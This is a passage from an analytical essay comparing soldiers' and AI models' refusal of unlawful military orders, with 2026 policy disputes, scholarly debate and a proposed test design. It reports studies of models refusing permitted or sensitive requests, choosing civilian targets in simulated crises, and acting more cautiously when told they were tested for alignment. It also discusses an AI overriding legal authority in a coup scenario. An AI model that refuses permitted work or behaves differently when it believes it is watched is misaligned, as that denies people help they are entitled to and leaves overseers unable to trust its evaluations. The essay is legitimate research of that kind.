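Shared error is most dangerous for orders that need many people, such as an order to carry out a coup. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines a future military in which thousands of officers each control part of an automated force. Someone then tells an AI system to combine their control in a single terminal. Each officer might have refused an order, but whoever held the terminal would no longer need any of them.

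Real soldiers' decisions are not independent, because they hear the same briefing and trust the same commander. Suppose half of the unlawful orders look suspicious and the other half look routine, and each soldier has a 19 percent chance of refusing a suspicious order and a 1 percent chance of refusing a routine one. Each soldier still refuses 10 percent of unlawful orders on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten refuses a given order is only about 49 percent on average, because nearly all the refusals concern the suspicious orders. Soldiers also influence each other, so one refusal can prompt others, as it did at Józefów.

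Copies of a model need not all make the same decision either, since they may receive different facts and their answers can vary at random. If ten copies made the same decision half the time and decided independently the other half, the chance of at least one refusal would be about 38 percent. The same calculation applies to false alarms. If ten soldiers each objected independently to a tenth of lawful orders, about 65 percent of those orders would draw at least one objection.

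Buying models from different companies would help only if those models made different mistakes. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of military decisions, found that the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused to answer scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict. None of the nine models tested refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. The models were avoiding a sensitive topic rather than judging an order, but their refusals show that rival companies' models can behave alike.

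### Whether a machine should refuse

In 2026 the American government and AI companies argued mostly about what armies may use a model for, and much less about whether the model should refuse an order. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, according to Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon rejected these limits on February 27. The Pentagon wanted terms that allowed "any lawful use", which leave open who decides what is lawful.

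Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in March that he worried about a developer tampering with a model and about models that "do not follow instructions", according to Defense One (2026). A model that refused an order as unlawful might look much like the malfunction he feared. An Anthropic official worried instead that the company had not validated its model for compiling lists of targets. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question* (2026).

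In March 2026, Australia's defense department adopted an AI policy that requires systems to comply with domestic and international law. But a writer in The Cove describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorize a strike and no settled standard for deciding.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) states that they cannot delegate this judgment to machines. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* accepts tools that support the judgment, such as software that alerts troops to civilians or protective emblems. It also warns that people under pressure tend to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, and may become a "human rubber stamp". This position is more compatible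 with a system that flags unlawful orders than with one that decides for the commander.

Scholars disagree about whether AI should refuse orders. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, consider whether a robot should refuse orders that are manifestly unlawful, that breach the law of armed conflict or the rules of engagement in other ways, or that merely seem immoral. The broader the grounds, the more lawful orders the robot would probably reject. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, objects that a weapon that refuses prevents its user from choosing to follow the law, so the user neither complies with it nor breaks it. That may be true, but the lives of a family in the target house matter more than the user's moral agency. A system that only flagged the order would preserve the user's choice, but it would also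 let the user commit the crime.

Davidson asks what a military AI should do when government lawyers cannot be trusted. In his scenario, a general orders an AI-run force to secure the Capitol and produces a memo in which the Office of Legal Counsel calls the deployment lawful. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, but does not know that the office's head is an associate of the general. It may assist a coup if it obeys, but refusing would put its own judgment above that of a legitimate legal authority.

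This scenario is less far-fetched because the torture memos came from the same office. An AI that always deferred would have accepted those memos, but one that never deferred would give the company that trained it considerable power over an elected government. Flagging the problem to several independent authorities seems a sensible compromise when there is time, though there may not be time during a coup.

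### What tests of language models have measured

Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight language models 322 prompts asking for help with violations of the Red Cross's list of 161 customary rules of war. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, refused over 98 percent, according to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025). These rates look far better than the results in the surveys of soldiers, but the prompts were openly unlawful, and the test could not detect whether the models would also refuse lawful requests.

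*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tested three models, including GPT-4o, in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets, with violation rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. GPT-4o did worse when nobody asked it to break the law, so its refusals of explicit requests were a poor guide to its own choices. Human fighters have a similar problem if Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard are right that most violations happen without a specific order.

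These models are now old. *WARBENCH* tested newer ones in January and February 2026, on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. It separately scored whether a model mentioned the legal limits that applied, whether its plan respected them, and whether it refused to answer. The table shows three of the nine models, and the last one listed is small enough to run on a laptop.

| Model | Legal limits mentioned | Plans that complied | Refused to answer |
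|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.4% | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 84.1% | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.4% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models mostly break the law because they fail to recognize that it applies, since the models that mentioned more legal limits also complied with the law more often. But stronger models would probably do better on both measures even if recognition did not cause compliance. All nine models also complied slightly more often than they mentioned the limits, so they may have produced some lawful plans without recognizing that the law applied.

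A model can also recognize what is wrong with a rule and still refuse to help someone get around it. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. The models refused 75.4 percent of the requests. In 57.5 percent of cases they discussed what undermined the rule, but they often still declined to help.

None of these tests gave the same questions to soldiers or military lawyers, so there is no human score to compare with Claude's 92 percent. Three military law experts wrote the scoring rules for *WARBENCH*, and three language models, which were also among the models tested, applied them. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* cites a wargame study called *Human vs. Machine*, but playing a wargame is a different task from judging an order.

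### A fair comparison

A fair test would give soldiers, officers, legal advisers and AI systems the same set of orders. It could include 100 unlawful orders, some of them manifestly unlawful, and 200 lawful ones. Some of the lawful orders should look bad, such as a permissible strike that will probably kill a civilian, because otherwise participants could score well by objecting to anything unpleasant. If advisers recognized 90 percent of the unlawful orders and a model recognized 80 percent, the gap could easily be due to chance with only 25 unlawful orders, but probably not with 100.

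A panel of military lawyers from several countries would first have to agree on which orders were unlawful. Orders that divided the panel would need separate scoring. *WARBENCH* turned proportionality into a checklist, which makes scoring consistent but hides real disagreement. For a contested strike, researchers could instead check whether the system's answer falls within the range experienced advisers give.

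Soldiers and legal advisers should also be compared on the same facts. Researchers could give half of each group only what a soldier in the field would know and the other half the full target file. If soldiers with the file did nearly as well as advisers with the file, the advisers' usual advantage would come mainly from information rather than legal skill. The task would still be easier than judging a real order, because participants would read that a person had surrendered, whereas a soldier or a drone has to recognize the surrender.

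People and machines should have the same deadline for judging orders, perhaps 30 seconds for one set and an hour for another. They should also be tested in the condition in which they would serve. Lack of sleep made Norwegian cadets worse at foreseeing moral problems. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to run on less memory cut its compliance in *WARBENCH* from 31 percent to 7.5 percent, so testing the full model would be little help in predicting how a compressed copy on a drone would behave.

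Soldiers and AI models must also be given the same wording. When researchers told 20 models that they were "tested for alignment with human values", the models' average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 on a 100-point scale. Reminders of the duty to disobey unlawful orders also changed American troops' answers. Researchers should leave out such hints unless they give them to both groups and measure the effect.

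For each order, participants would say whether it was lawful and how sure they were. They would also say whether they would carry it out, question it, refuse it or report it. Asking about the law first might encourage people to refuse, so a randomly chosen half should answer the question about action first. The answers about lawfulness would allow a fairer comparison between soldiers and models, because soldiers risk prison if they refuse an order, while models face no punishment.

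Researchers could test the whole chain by having teams of a soldier, a commander and a lawyer judge the orders with and without an AI system. They should include some orders that the system gets wrong, to see whether the team notices the error or accepts it. They could also run many copies of the system on each order and measure how often the copies miss the same one, which would replace the invented figure of 38 percent.
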